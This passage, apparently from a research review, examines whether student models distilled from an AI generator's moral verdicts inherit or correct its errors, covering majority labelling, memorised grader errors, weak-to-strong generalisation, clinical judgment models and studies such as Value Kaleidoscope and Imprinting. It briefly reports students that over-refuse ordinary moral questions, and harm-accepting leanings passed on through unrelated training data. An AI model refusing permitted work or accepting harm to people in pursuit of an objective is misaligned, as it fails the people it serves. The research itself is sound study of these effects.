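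Majority labels make a student steady at any temperature if there are enough votes behind each label. But a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label, so the student can't learn which of the generator's verdicts were close. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing literature that raises the same objection to majority labels from human annotators, whose disagreements can be informative. The objection is strongest for moral cases, where a split may mean that the considerations are balanced.

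Some developers might compromise by keeping the generator's two most likely answers. According to a theoretical analysis in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), a student trained on the single top answer is sure to be right only if the right label beats every wrong one by a certain margin, the same condition its teacher needs. A student trained on the top two answers only needs the right label to be the most common. This could help with the five verdicts of the Reddit study, but a yes/no question has only two answers, so keeping the top two would exclude nothing.

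Full probabilities carry the most information per case. But if the generator reasons before it answers, its final probabilities of "yes" and "no" reflect only the argument it has just written, so the developer still needs many samples.

Training on probabilities doesn't make the student more decisive either. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained language models from scratch this way, and most of the students whose predictions improved became less confident. Training on single answers has had mixed effects. Cui and Pei found that students trained on them varied less than the teacher in one experiment and very slightly more in another. A steady verdict at temperature 0 therefore isn't evidence that the student is confident in it.

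### Memorised labels and small students

Noise cancels only if the student doesn't learn the random errors in individual labels. A large model trained for enough passes over a small dataset can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and it will then repeat those errors as consistently as its other verdicts.

The order in which a student learns gives it some protection from its generator's errors. Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, trained T5-base (220 million parameters) on sentence diagrams produced by OpenAI's Codex (175 billion). The student learned the more accurate diagrams first. Partway through training, its own diagrams were sometimes better than Codex's, and further training pushed it towards Codex's worse versions. It still scored higher than Codex at the end, 77.2 against 74.5. Training only on the diagrams it had fitted best raised its score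 to 78.1. Codex's mistakes weren't purely random, so some of the gain may have come from correcting systematic errors.

Yue and Vance tested memorisation with a grader whose errors had no learnable pattern. It accepted a wrong answer whenever a scrambling formula mapped that answer to a fixed 35% of values. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the students' wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35–36% on new ones, which is chance. The students had memorised the grader's errors on the training questions, and those errors did not carry over to new ones. A student may therefore look noisy or wrong on its training cases and still be fairly free of these errors on new cases.

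A student seems to inherit less of what its teacher memorised when it trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished sentences. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) identified 1,955 passages that a teacher had memorised and a comparison model had not, and the student had memorised only 18 of them. In earlier work on machine translation, students trained on the teacher's finished sentences usually inherited what it had memorised.

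Making the student smaller leaves it less room to memorise, but a very small one can't represent the generator's tendencies either. In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) describes models that identify the particle behind a spray of debris. A student with 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher as the same model trained without a teacher. A student too small for moral verdicts might give steady answers by applying a crude rule, such as always blaming whoever broke a promise. Its errors would then come from that rule rather than from the generator.

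Even a student of the right size can learn the wrong verdict in a close case. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time on eleven nearly identical cases, and the student sees one label for each. If the student adopts the majority label, it has about a 75% chance of learning the right verdict. If many students were trained this way, each on its own set of eleven labels, about a quarter would give the wrong verdict every time, yet each would look perfectly consistent if tested alone. With 101 such cases, the chance of learning the right verdict rises to about 98%.

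## What happens to the errors the generator makes every time?

A student that fits its generator's verdicts well also learns the generator's systematic errors, because collecting more samples doesn't remove them.

### Why matching preserves bias

In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove a strong version of this in a setting much simpler than a language model. Their teacher learns by kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number for a new case from the numbers attached to similar cases, with a penalty that pulls every prediction towards zero. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which restrains training to favour simpler or smoother predictions. It limits the influence of noisy labels, but if it is too strong, the teacher's predictions stay too close to zero however many labelled cases it learns from.

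The student never sees those labels and learns instead from the teacher's predictions on further cases. Yamamoto and Wainwright construct problems in which the student's average squared error stays above a fixed level, no matter how many labelled cases the teacher had or how strongly the developer regularises the student. The proof shows that such problems exist, but doesn't cover every biased teacher. In their simulations with other kernels and with small neural networks, though, the matching student's error also levelled off well above the error of the alternative they propose.

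In that alternative, the teacher estimates the student's errors instead of supplying answers. In each round, the developer trains the teacher to predict the student's residuals, the gaps between the student's predictions and the true labels on the labelled cases. The developer then uses the teacher's predictions for the new cases to adjust the student.

Suppose the right score for a group of cases is 8, and the teacher's penalty makes it predict half of whatever number it learns from. A student that matches this teacher predicts 4 and stays there. Under the alternative, when the student is at 4, the teacher estimates its 4-point shortfall as 2, and the student moves to 6. The next estimates are 1 and 0.5, which move the student to 7 and then 7.5, and further rounds bring it closer to 8. The teacher's bias slows the correction but no longer changes the score the student approaches. In the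 constructed problems, this method's error shrinks as fast as any method could achieve with the same data.

The method works only because every round uses true labels. It requires retraining the teacher each time, so it can't be used to distil a finished generator. For moral verdicts, a developer would need reference verdicts on one set of cases to correct the student on another, and the student would learn any mistakes in those verdicts. The method also can't correct an error that the teacher can't detect. For example, if the teacher doesn't distinguish former smokers from other patients, it won't estimate a shortfall specific to them.

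### When right answers die out

Training can also make a generator's errors more consistent. In the 100-case example, the generator's modal verdict is wrong on 30 cases. The generator still gets 6.5 of those right by luck, but a student that always gives the modal verdict gets all 30 wrong.

The loss can also happen gradually. Suppose a developer labels each case with the majority verdict from three samples, trains a student that learns the resulting probabilities perfectly, and runs it at temperature 1. Each later student is trained the same way on the previous student's samples. If one student gives the right verdict with probability p, the next gives it with probability 3p² − 2p³.

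| Round | Right on all 100 cases | Right on the 70 with a right mode | Right on the 30 with a wrong mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 63.5 | 57.0 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 61.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 0.0 |

Total accuracy rises in every round, so someone who checks only the total will not notice the right answers disappearing from the last column. By the fifth round, for most of those 30 cases, even thousands of samples would be unlikely to include a right answer.

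Something similar happens in mathematics when models train on the majority answer among their own samples. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three small models trained this way, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across two benchmarks, the models went from failure to success on 0.7% of problems and became less accurate on 21.6%. Llama 3.2 3B became less accurate on 53.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

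The model must still have solved some of the declining problems part of the time, because the other 46.2% of problems could contribute at most 46.2 points to the final accuracy. But on the problems that got worse or stayed wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. In the 100-case example, a right verdict that starts with a majority never loses it. In real training it can, presumably because a vote among a limited number of samples sometimes picks the wrong answer and because training on one problem changes the answers to others.

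The damage also depends on the model and the details of training. For Qwen3 4B, a stronger model, accuracy fell on only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems. Three research groups trained Llama 3.2 3B on this benchmark with the same basic method and reported final accuracies of 52.1%, 57.4% and 61.6%. Wang and colleagues used a modified method and found that the model recovered about 90% of the problems that most of its original samples had solved.

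They also describe a complete collapse. Qwen2.5 1.5B started with 0.8% accuracy, about eight right answers in 960 samples, on 30 hard problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. During training, the model's samples for each problem came to agree almost completely, while its accuracy fell to zero. This run shows that near-perfect agreement can develop while almost every training label is wrong. It doesn't indicate how much harm is typical, because the model had very little accuracy to lose.

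Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that wrong majorities were much more common on harder problems. To bring in outside evidence, they have a second model turn each solution into a short program and run it, and they give solutions that pass this check extra weight in the vote. This raised a small mathematics model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.8% under ordinary voting to 20.8%. Running a program cannot show whether a moral verdict is right. A developer could check the facts and calculations in a moral argument, but that would help only where the wrong verdict depends on them.

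Lin and colleagues try to limit the damage without outside evidence. Their method reduces the reward on problems where the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates on problems where a once-contested answer has become dominant. For Llama 3.2 3B, this cut the share of declining problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the method protects minority answers whether they are right or wrong. On the 100 cases, it would tend to preserve both the right verdicts that the generator gives 30% of the time and the wrong ones it gives 40% of the time.

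As with the mislabelled digits, a right answer in mathematics can win the vote with well under half of the samples, but on a yes/no moral question it needs more than half. On the other hand, these models trained repeatedly on their own votes, whereas a student usually learns once from a fixed generator. The repeated losses in the table would arise only if developers trained a chain of students, each on the verdicts of the one before.

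### Students that outperform a weaker teacher

Students sometimes avoid errors that their teacher makes every time. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the best-known way to study this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024, first released in 2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on half of a labelled dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model separately on the true labels to set a ceiling. If the small model scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

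Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, including four from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions about justice, duties, virtues and wellbeing. The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but only about a quarter when the supervisor was the smallest model. On a separate task, students predicted which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, and they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. That task is arguably closer to moral judgment than most of the language tasks are.

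Repeated sampling can't explain these gains. The supervisor supplied its probabilities on the language tasks and its most likely move on the chess puzzles, so querying it again would have produced the same labels. If one of these trained supervisors is treated as the generator, all of its errors are systematic.

The students copied some of those errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and their accuracy on the true labels often peaked before training ended. Larger students copied less. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's more confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

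The extra term helps only if the student's own answers are usually better than the labels. It failed on some tasks, including some where larger models do worse even with true labels. If a student started with the same moral bias as its generator, the term would strengthen that bias. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic, because material similar to the test questions probably appeared in the students' pretraining data, the large body of text a language model first learns from.

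### Knowledge the teacher lacks

Pretraining is the most obvious source of correction. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a task with an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. The student already knows the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part from the teacher's labels, so it ends up more accurate than the teacher. This works only if the student already has the knowledge the teacher lacks and doesn't lose it when trained on the teacher's labels.

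A moral case can fit this description when the generator's error is about a fact. Suppose a generator weighs honesty against harm sensibly, but always misjudges dilemmas involving a certain medicine because nothing in its training indicated that the medicine is addictive. A student that knows the medicine is addictive could learn how to weigh honesty against harm from the generator's other verdicts, and then judge the dilemmas about the medicine correctly. If the generator instead gives honesty too little weight, the student would need to start with a better sense of how much honesty matters.

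### Smoother or better-suited students

A student can also improve on its teacher by having more suitable regularisation. Moniri and Hassani study this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. A teacher whose penalty is too small fits the noise in its training labels, and a student with its own penalty can smooth out the resulting errors.

There is an ideal penalty for such a teacher. If the teacher's penalty is at or above that level, no student of this kind can outperform it. If the teacher's penalty is lower, a student with more training cases than features can outperform it by using a small enough penalty. A student with fewer cases than features may need a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. A student can therefore smooth out predictions that vary too much, but can't restore distinctions that its teacher has smoothed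 away. Yamamoto and Wainwright's biased teacher has lost distinctions in this way.

Moniri and Hassani also consider students that penalise some combinations of features more than others. If the pattern of penalties suits the task, the student can outperform even a teacher with the ideal uniform penalty. Such a pattern might come from the student's architecture or pretraining, but it must fit the truth better than the teacher's pattern does.

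Many of the stable moral errors described earlier resemble excessive smoothing. A model that answers "no" to almost every question, for example, ignores details that should change its verdict. If this comparison holds, regularising the student more strongly won't help. Stronger regularisation would be more useful if the generator's verdicts depended on accidental features of the examples it learned from.

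### Fewer relevant dimensions

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discrepancies are Virtue* how a student can improve on its teacher even when both can learn the task well. They count the dimensions each model uses to represent the task, meaning the independent features that affect its predictions. In their example, one model identifies a car's brand from its logo, which takes few features, while another uses the car's whole design, which takes many.

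Suppose the teacher uses d_w dimensions and learns from n noisy labels, and the student uses d_s dimensions and learns from N of the teacher's labels. Let d_both measure the overlap between their dimensions. Leaving out a common factor, the variances of the two models are

teacher: d_w / n

student: d_both / n + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_both) / n

The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the dimensions they share. Errors in the teacher's other dimensions act like random label noise in the student's training, and most of them average out.

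With d_w = 100, d_s = 20, d_both = 10, n = 1,000 and N = 2,000, the teacher's variance is 0.1 and the student's is about 0.011. If the student uses exactly the same 100 dimensions as the teacher, its variance is also 0.1, however many labels it gets. Dong and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Goel and others in which students gained less the more they resembled their teachers.

This result concerns variance, and Dong and colleagues assume that both models have small biases. But the variance comes from noise in the teacher's training labels, so once the teacher is trained, it repeats the resulting mistakes every time. A student can therefore correct errors that its teacher always makes, and in the theory this gain counts as a reduction in variance.

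Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, describe such gains more generally. They prove that, averaged over the randomness of training,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + remainder

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The remainder is zero if the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student.

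Suppose two equally likely training runs produce teachers that give the right verdict on a case probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and a student trained on either teacher gives it 0.7. The teachers' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The student's squared error is 0.09, and the misfit between student and teacher is 0.04, which accounts for the whole gain. The student is more accurate than the second teacher but less accurate than the first, so whether a developer sees an improvement depends on which teacher they have. The remaining 0.09 comes from the teachers' shared tendency to give the right verdict too little probability, which averaging over them can't remove. Correcting it requires an advantage that no retrained teacher would have, such as better knowledge or better-suited regularisation.

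### Errors that vary across related cases

A student can also correct errors that the generator makes every time on some cases but not on similar ones. Suppose ten dilemmas differ only in names and setting, and the generator always gives the right verdict on seven of them and always the wrong one on three. Drawing more samples would never remove the three errors. But a student that treats the ten cases as alike learns to give the right verdict a probability of 70%, and at temperature 0 it gets all ten right. The student follows the majority verdict across cases rather than across samples of a single case, so if the generator were wrong on seven of the ten, the student would get all ten wrong.

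Lang and others gave a theory of this effect for classification in 2024. As Xu and colleagues summarise it, a student can correct a weak teacher's errors if, roughly, the wrongly labelled cases lie close to enough correctly labelled ones and the student gives the same answer when a case changes slightly.

This kind of correction might work on some of the variation that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they retold Reddit dilemmas from another viewpoint. A student that learned from several retellings of each dilemma, and treated them as one case, could average out some of the differences. This would improve its accuracy only where the generator was right in most of the retellings. The changes in verdict also followed a pattern, so some of the error would remain.

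Whether errors count as inconsistent also depends on what the student learns from them. When Gemma 3 12B answered "no" to both versions of a mirrored dilemma, its answers favoured opposite outcomes, so they would contradict each other for a student that learned which outcome to favour. But both answers fit the rule "answer no", and a student that learns this rule reproduces the error perfectly. A student trained on one-word answers will probably learn the rule, since nothing in the labels contradicts it. Recording the outcome each answer supports would put the contradiction in the data, but wouldn't show which outcome is right.

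### When student and generator share their pretraining

Most of these routes require the student to differ from its generator in a useful way. Language models often learn from much the same web text, and sometimes the student and the generator are versions of a single pretrained model. If a generator's bias comes from pretraining, the student may have the same bias before it is trained on any of the generator's verdicts.

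Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where such biases come from. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, including framing effects and a preference for the status quo. None of the 32 measurements directly tests moral verdicts.

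The models' biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues scored different ways of grouping the models on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean tighter and better separated groups. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Even the highest score indicates loose groups, so the pretrained model did not fully determine the biases. The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

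This is compatible with Cheung and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 had no preference for inaction or for "no" until its developer fine-tuned it as a chatbot. Fine-tuning can bring out a bias that was barely measurable before, while the pretrained model largely determines the bias's direction. Itzhak and colleagues' pretrained models also showed little bias on the measures where the two later differed most. One of these was the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, one version of this bias went from −0.03 to 0.50 when T5 received its original fine-tuning and from 0.04 to −0.32 when OLMo received its own. After the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, the bias kept its original direction in most versions of each model.

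The evidence suggests that a student based on the same pretrained model as its generator would have difficulty correcting the generator's biases, because it has little knowledge that the generator lacks and probably represents moral cases in much the same dimensions. It could still average out errors that vary across related cases, or errors that entered through noise in the generator's later training. However, the evidence is limited to a few older models and to fine-tuning on general instructions, and fine-tuning on a large set of one generator's moral verdicts might have a stronger influence.

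A student based on a different pretrained model from the generator's has more scope to correct the generator's consistent errors. The models in the Reddit study often disagreed with one another, so their moral leanings differ considerably. Some of the student's better initial verdicts may survive training, but its own biases may also replace correct verdicts from the generator. A student more capable than the generator should start out with the better answer more often on questions of fact, but it won't necessarily have better moral priorities. Many students in ordinary distillation are also smaller than their generators, whereas Burns and colleagues studied larger students.

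Models from many developers share some biases. In the kidney study, for example, most models nearly always chose a random draw. If that is a mistake, a student based on almost any of those models would probably start with it, and the generator's labels would reinforce it. Correcting it would probably require something from outside both models, such as reference verdicts or a written principle about how past behaviour should count.

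## What do known cases of a student beating its source show?

The case with the best measurements involves psychologists and simple formulas. Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only eleven scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg (1970) reanalysed these ratings in *Man Versus Model of Man* to test whether a formula derived from a psychologist's ratings could outperform that psychologist.

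Goldberg fitted a separate linear model to each psychologist's ratings. Each model was a weighted sum of the eleven scores, with the weights that best reproduced those ratings. The fitting didn't use the patients' diagnoses, so the ratings were each model's only source of information about the right answers, just as a generator's verdicts are for a student trained on them.

Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between ratings and these diagnoses. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and approaches 1 as they match more closely. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models each outperformed the psychologist they had learned from. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the remaining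 patients, 79% still outperformed their psychologists.

### Where the linear models gained

To explain the gain, Goldberg used the lens-model equation, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's theory of judgment:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The symbols have these meanings, with the values for the typical psychologist in brackets:

- r_a is the accuracy of the psychologist's ratings (0.28).
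- R_e is the accuracy of the best linear model, whose weights come from the diagnoses themselves (0.46).
- R_s is how closely a linear model can reproduce the psychologist's ratings (0.77).
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two models, which is high if the psychologist weighs the scores roughly as the best model does (0.68).
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the psychologist picks up something useful that a weighted sum of the scores misses (0.08).

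A model of the psychologist applies the psychologist's weights without deviation. Its R_s is therefore 1, the second term vanishes, and its accuracy is G × R_e, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Perfect consistency raises accuracy by G × R_e × (1 − R_s), about 0.07, while losing the second term lowers it by about 0.05. The net gain, calculated from unrounded figures, is just under 0.03.

Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient and fitted a linear model to the averages.

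| | Accuracy of ratings | Accuracy of linear model | R_s | Gain from consistency | Loss of non-linear skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Average of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The averaged ratings were more accurate than the typical psychologist or the typical model, but a linear model of them was slightly less accurate than the ratings themselves. Averaging had already cancelled much of the variation that a linear model removes, so modelling offered less benefit. It also discarded more useful information. C rose from 0.08 to 0.13, presumably because the psychologists shared some valid insights that their individual quirks had partly hidden.

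We would expect this if the models of individual psychologists gained mainly by reducing noise, but the equation doesn't prove that they did. R_s is below 1 if a psychologist is inconsistent or always follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as considering one score only when another is high. A linear model removes both the inconsistency and any such rule, so some of its gain may come from dropping a rule that was consistently wrong. The average pools 29 people, so it cancels stable differences between them as well as each person's lapses. Its closest counterpart is a vote among several language models rather than repeated samples from one generator.

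The models kept the psychologists' mistaken weights. The best linear model reached a correlation of 0.46, and the typical model of a psychologist fell 0.15 short of that because its weights differed from the best ones. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser, from a 1965 book on personnel decisions, that a model of judges' decisions will misuse any information the judges share a misconception about. A general tendency to rate patients as too ill doesn't affect correlations, so these figures couldn't show that kind of systematic error.

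### Models with random weights

In 1971, Robyn Dawes explained such gains by supposing that people apply valid principles inconsistently, and that a model of their judgments keeps the principles without the effects of fatigue and headaches. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he wrote "I was wrong" and withdrew that explanation.

A test of 10,000 randomly weighted linear models for each task changed Dawes's mind. People had chosen which scores to include and whether each should count for or against the outcome, but the size of each weight was random. Dawes compared these models with human judges, models fitted to the judges, and models that weighted every score equally. The table shows the average correlation with the right answer.

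| Task | Judge | Judge's model | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

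On Goldberg's data, a model not trained on any psychologist's ratings achieved about two-thirds of the gain. Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in the three academic tasks, and equal weights beat the judges' models in all five tasks.

Dawes explains that the exact weights hardly matter as long as they have the right sign. Suppose one score has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome, and someone sets its weight 0.3 too high or too low. The average squared error of the predictions increases by only about 20%. A judge's weights are usually good enough, as are most random ones, so almost any formula of this kind will predict well when the outcome rises or falls steadily with each score. Dawes wasn't quite ready to abandon the idea that a model distils a judge's expertise, but these results gave it little support.

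A student can outperform its source because the student's form suits the test. Suppose the reference verdicts in a set of dilemmas depend on adding up considerations for and against an action. A student that can only add up considerations might score well after learning little more from its source than which ones count for and which against. Its advantage would come from how it combines them. A language model is much more flexible than a weighted sum of eleven scores, so its form probably constrains its verdicts less.

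Later reviews confirm that models of judges are usually more accurate than the judges themselves, though by varying margins. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. People's average accuracy was 0.55 and that of their linear models was 0.64. But Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero when studies didn't report it, as many of the laboratory studies didn't. This amounts to assuming that the model captures everything valid in the person's judgments, so a judge whose weights are at all valid can't beat the model.

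*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy, because people rarely get it in real decisions. In the remaining 35 studies, which covered 52 tasks, the models were at least as accurate as the people on about four tasks in five, with an average gain in accuracy of 0.07. Experts' models gained 0.03 and novices' gained 0.12. After a correction for measurement error and similar problems, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23 and experts' models gained more than novices', so it is unclear whether poor judges benefit more from bootstrapping than good ones.

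All of this evidence concerns predictions, such as diagnoses, grades and share prices, and researchers could check most of them against a recorded outcome. When the moral reference is disputed, a low G might mean only that the judge has different priorities.

### Lists of values that raters preferred to GPT-4's

In *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), people preferred a student's moral output to that of the model it was distilled from. The output listed the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, rather than giving a verdict. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, the list might include honesty, which counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being, which counts in favour of it.

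GPT-4 wrote such lists for 31,000 situations, and Sorensen and colleagues used them to train Kaleido, a much smaller model whose main version has 3 billion parameters. Kaleido learned to propose items, score their relevance, classify them as supporting or opposing the action, and explain the connection. To make a list, the full system generates 100 candidate items, then removes near-duplicates and those with low relevance scores. Paid raters, two per situation, compared the results with GPT-4's lists for 200 new situations. The table shows how often the student won. GPT-4's own lists averaged 7.0 items.

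| Student | Preferred overall | Better coverage | More accurate | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the list in one go | 42.5% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 6.8 |
| Full system | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 8.2 |
| Full system, shorter lists | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 5.0 |
| Full system, longer lists | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% | 11.1 |
| No relevance filter | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% | 11.2 |
| Full system, 11 billion parameters | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% | 8.3 |

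The student in the first row had the same size and training data as the main version, but it wrote its whole list in one pass and lost to GPT-4. So training on GPT-4's lists was not enough to outperform GPT-4. The student did better than GPT-4 only when it could propose many items and choose among them, and GPT-4 was tested without that selection step.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the student's success. The first is that the student, though smaller, is still large enough to become a strong specialist when it learns from so much data. The one-pass student's defeat suggests this is not the full explanation. The second reason, that the relevance score acts as a critic, has better support. Among the systems with about 11 items per list, the one with the filter won 58.0% of comparisons overall, and the one without it won 51.9%. But each figure is based on about 400 ratings,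 so the six-point difference could be chance.

Raters also seem to have liked longer lists. The same system won 39.0% of comparisons with five items per list and 58.0% with eleven. It also scored higher for accuracy with the longer lists, although each added item is another chance to be wrong. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to prefer longer outputs. A student with 60 million parameters won only 32.0% of the time even though its lists averaged 8.5 items, so length can't explain everything. But no filtered list matched GPT-4's in length, so nobody can tell how much of the 55.5% came from the extra item or so.

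The filter's training suggests that the student reduced noise rather than systematic error. Its examples of relevant items were ones GPT-4 had listed for the situation, and its examples of irrelevant items came from GPT-4's lists for other situations. The relevance score therefore estimates what GPT-4 tends to list. GPT-4 might mention a friend's autonomy in one answer and leave it out of the next, and a student that has learned the tendency can restore the missing item, which would reduce noise. The student's own pretraining may also have covered values that GPT-4 tends to omit, but nothing in the filter's training rewarded adding them. Comparing the student with many pooled GPT-4 lists would have helped to show whether it only reduced noise.

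The classification of each item as supporting the action, opposing it, or depending on the context is the part of the output that most resembles a verdict. On 700 items, raters accepted 93.1% of GPT-4's classifications, 92.6% of the largest student's and 92.0% of the main version's. The students came close to GPT-4, the generator, but did not outperform it. They had little room to do so, because raters already accepted nearly all of GPT-4's classifications.

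Later researchers have built on this work as part of pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models reflect many human values instead of a single average. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) cites the data and the student as early work in the field, and *VISPA* (2026) names Value Kaleidoscope among the field's benchmarks. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) repeats the finding that people preferred Kaleido's lists. Researchers seem to have used the data more than they have scrutinized this finding.

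GPT-4 wrote the labels, so a benchmark that uses these data includes GPT-4's mistakes. All three annotators accepted 87% of the support-or-oppose labels they checked. The labels are therefore a reasonable reference for many purposes, but not for detecting whether a student has corrected GPT-4's remaining errors.

### Students that stayed close to their generators

Direct comparisons between a student's moral verdicts and its generator's are still rare. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a student and used Value Kaleidoscope as one of four moral tests. Their generators, Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, wrote out moral reasoning followed by a verdict. The prompts asked them to reason from first principles or to apply a theory of basic human values together with an ethics of care. The student, Llama 3.2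 3B, learned from both the reasoning and the verdicts.

The student became more accurate on all three tests that Chakraborty and colleagues report for it, and closed much of the gap with its generators, but didn't overtake them. Chakraborty and colleagues expect the quality of the generators' moral reasoning to limit this method, and say that the student may inherit biases from the generators' pretraining. A student this much smaller than its generators has a lot to learn before noise reduction could put it ahead, so the result is little evidence about whether a larger student would overtake them.

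*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction but uses a different baseline. Students distilled from a reasoning model scored 52.5% on average on ordinary moral questions, compared with 59.1% for models with standard instruction training. The students also refused to answer 32% of the questions on average, while the other models refused almost none. The comparison leaves out the generator, so the students could have inherited their poor performance from it or acquired it in training.

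In *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), students took on their generator's moral leanings without seeing any moral verdicts. Tang and Yen trained two copies of Qwen3 32B on the same 22 short scenarios, one towards accepting a risk of harm and the other towards avoiding it. Both copies then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train three smaller models with different pretraining.

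The students were tested in scenarios where a model managing an operation must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, Qwen3 32B | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Student, Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Student, Granite 4.1 8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

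The Qwen2.5 student of the harm-avoiding generator scored slightly higher than the generator, so it beat its source if every avoided harm counts as a correct verdict. But that generator's students were also less willing than untrained models to pursue the objective when only property was at risk. Tang and Yen interpret the change as a shift in how the students trade off safety against getting things done, not as better judgment about when harm matters.

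Different pretraining protected these students less than one might have hoped. The effect depended on the pairing of generator and student. It was weaker when the generators were versions of Mistral Small, and the Granite students of those generators hardly differed. Inspecting the training text would not have revealed the effect, because the two Qwen generators would have chosen different tokens at only about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" or "held". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the two Qwen2.5 students from 28 to 20.

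### A model trained on its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a model would judge moral cases better if training rewarded it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, using a logic program to check that each one involved two duties that could not both be fulfilled. A Gemma 4 model with about 4 billion effective parameters argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories in turn, including utilitarianism and care ethics.

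For each dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight answers. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders and judged which argued better. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training raised the probability of answers that won more comparisons. No human or separate model judged the answers, and the reward did not depend on which course of action an answer recommended.

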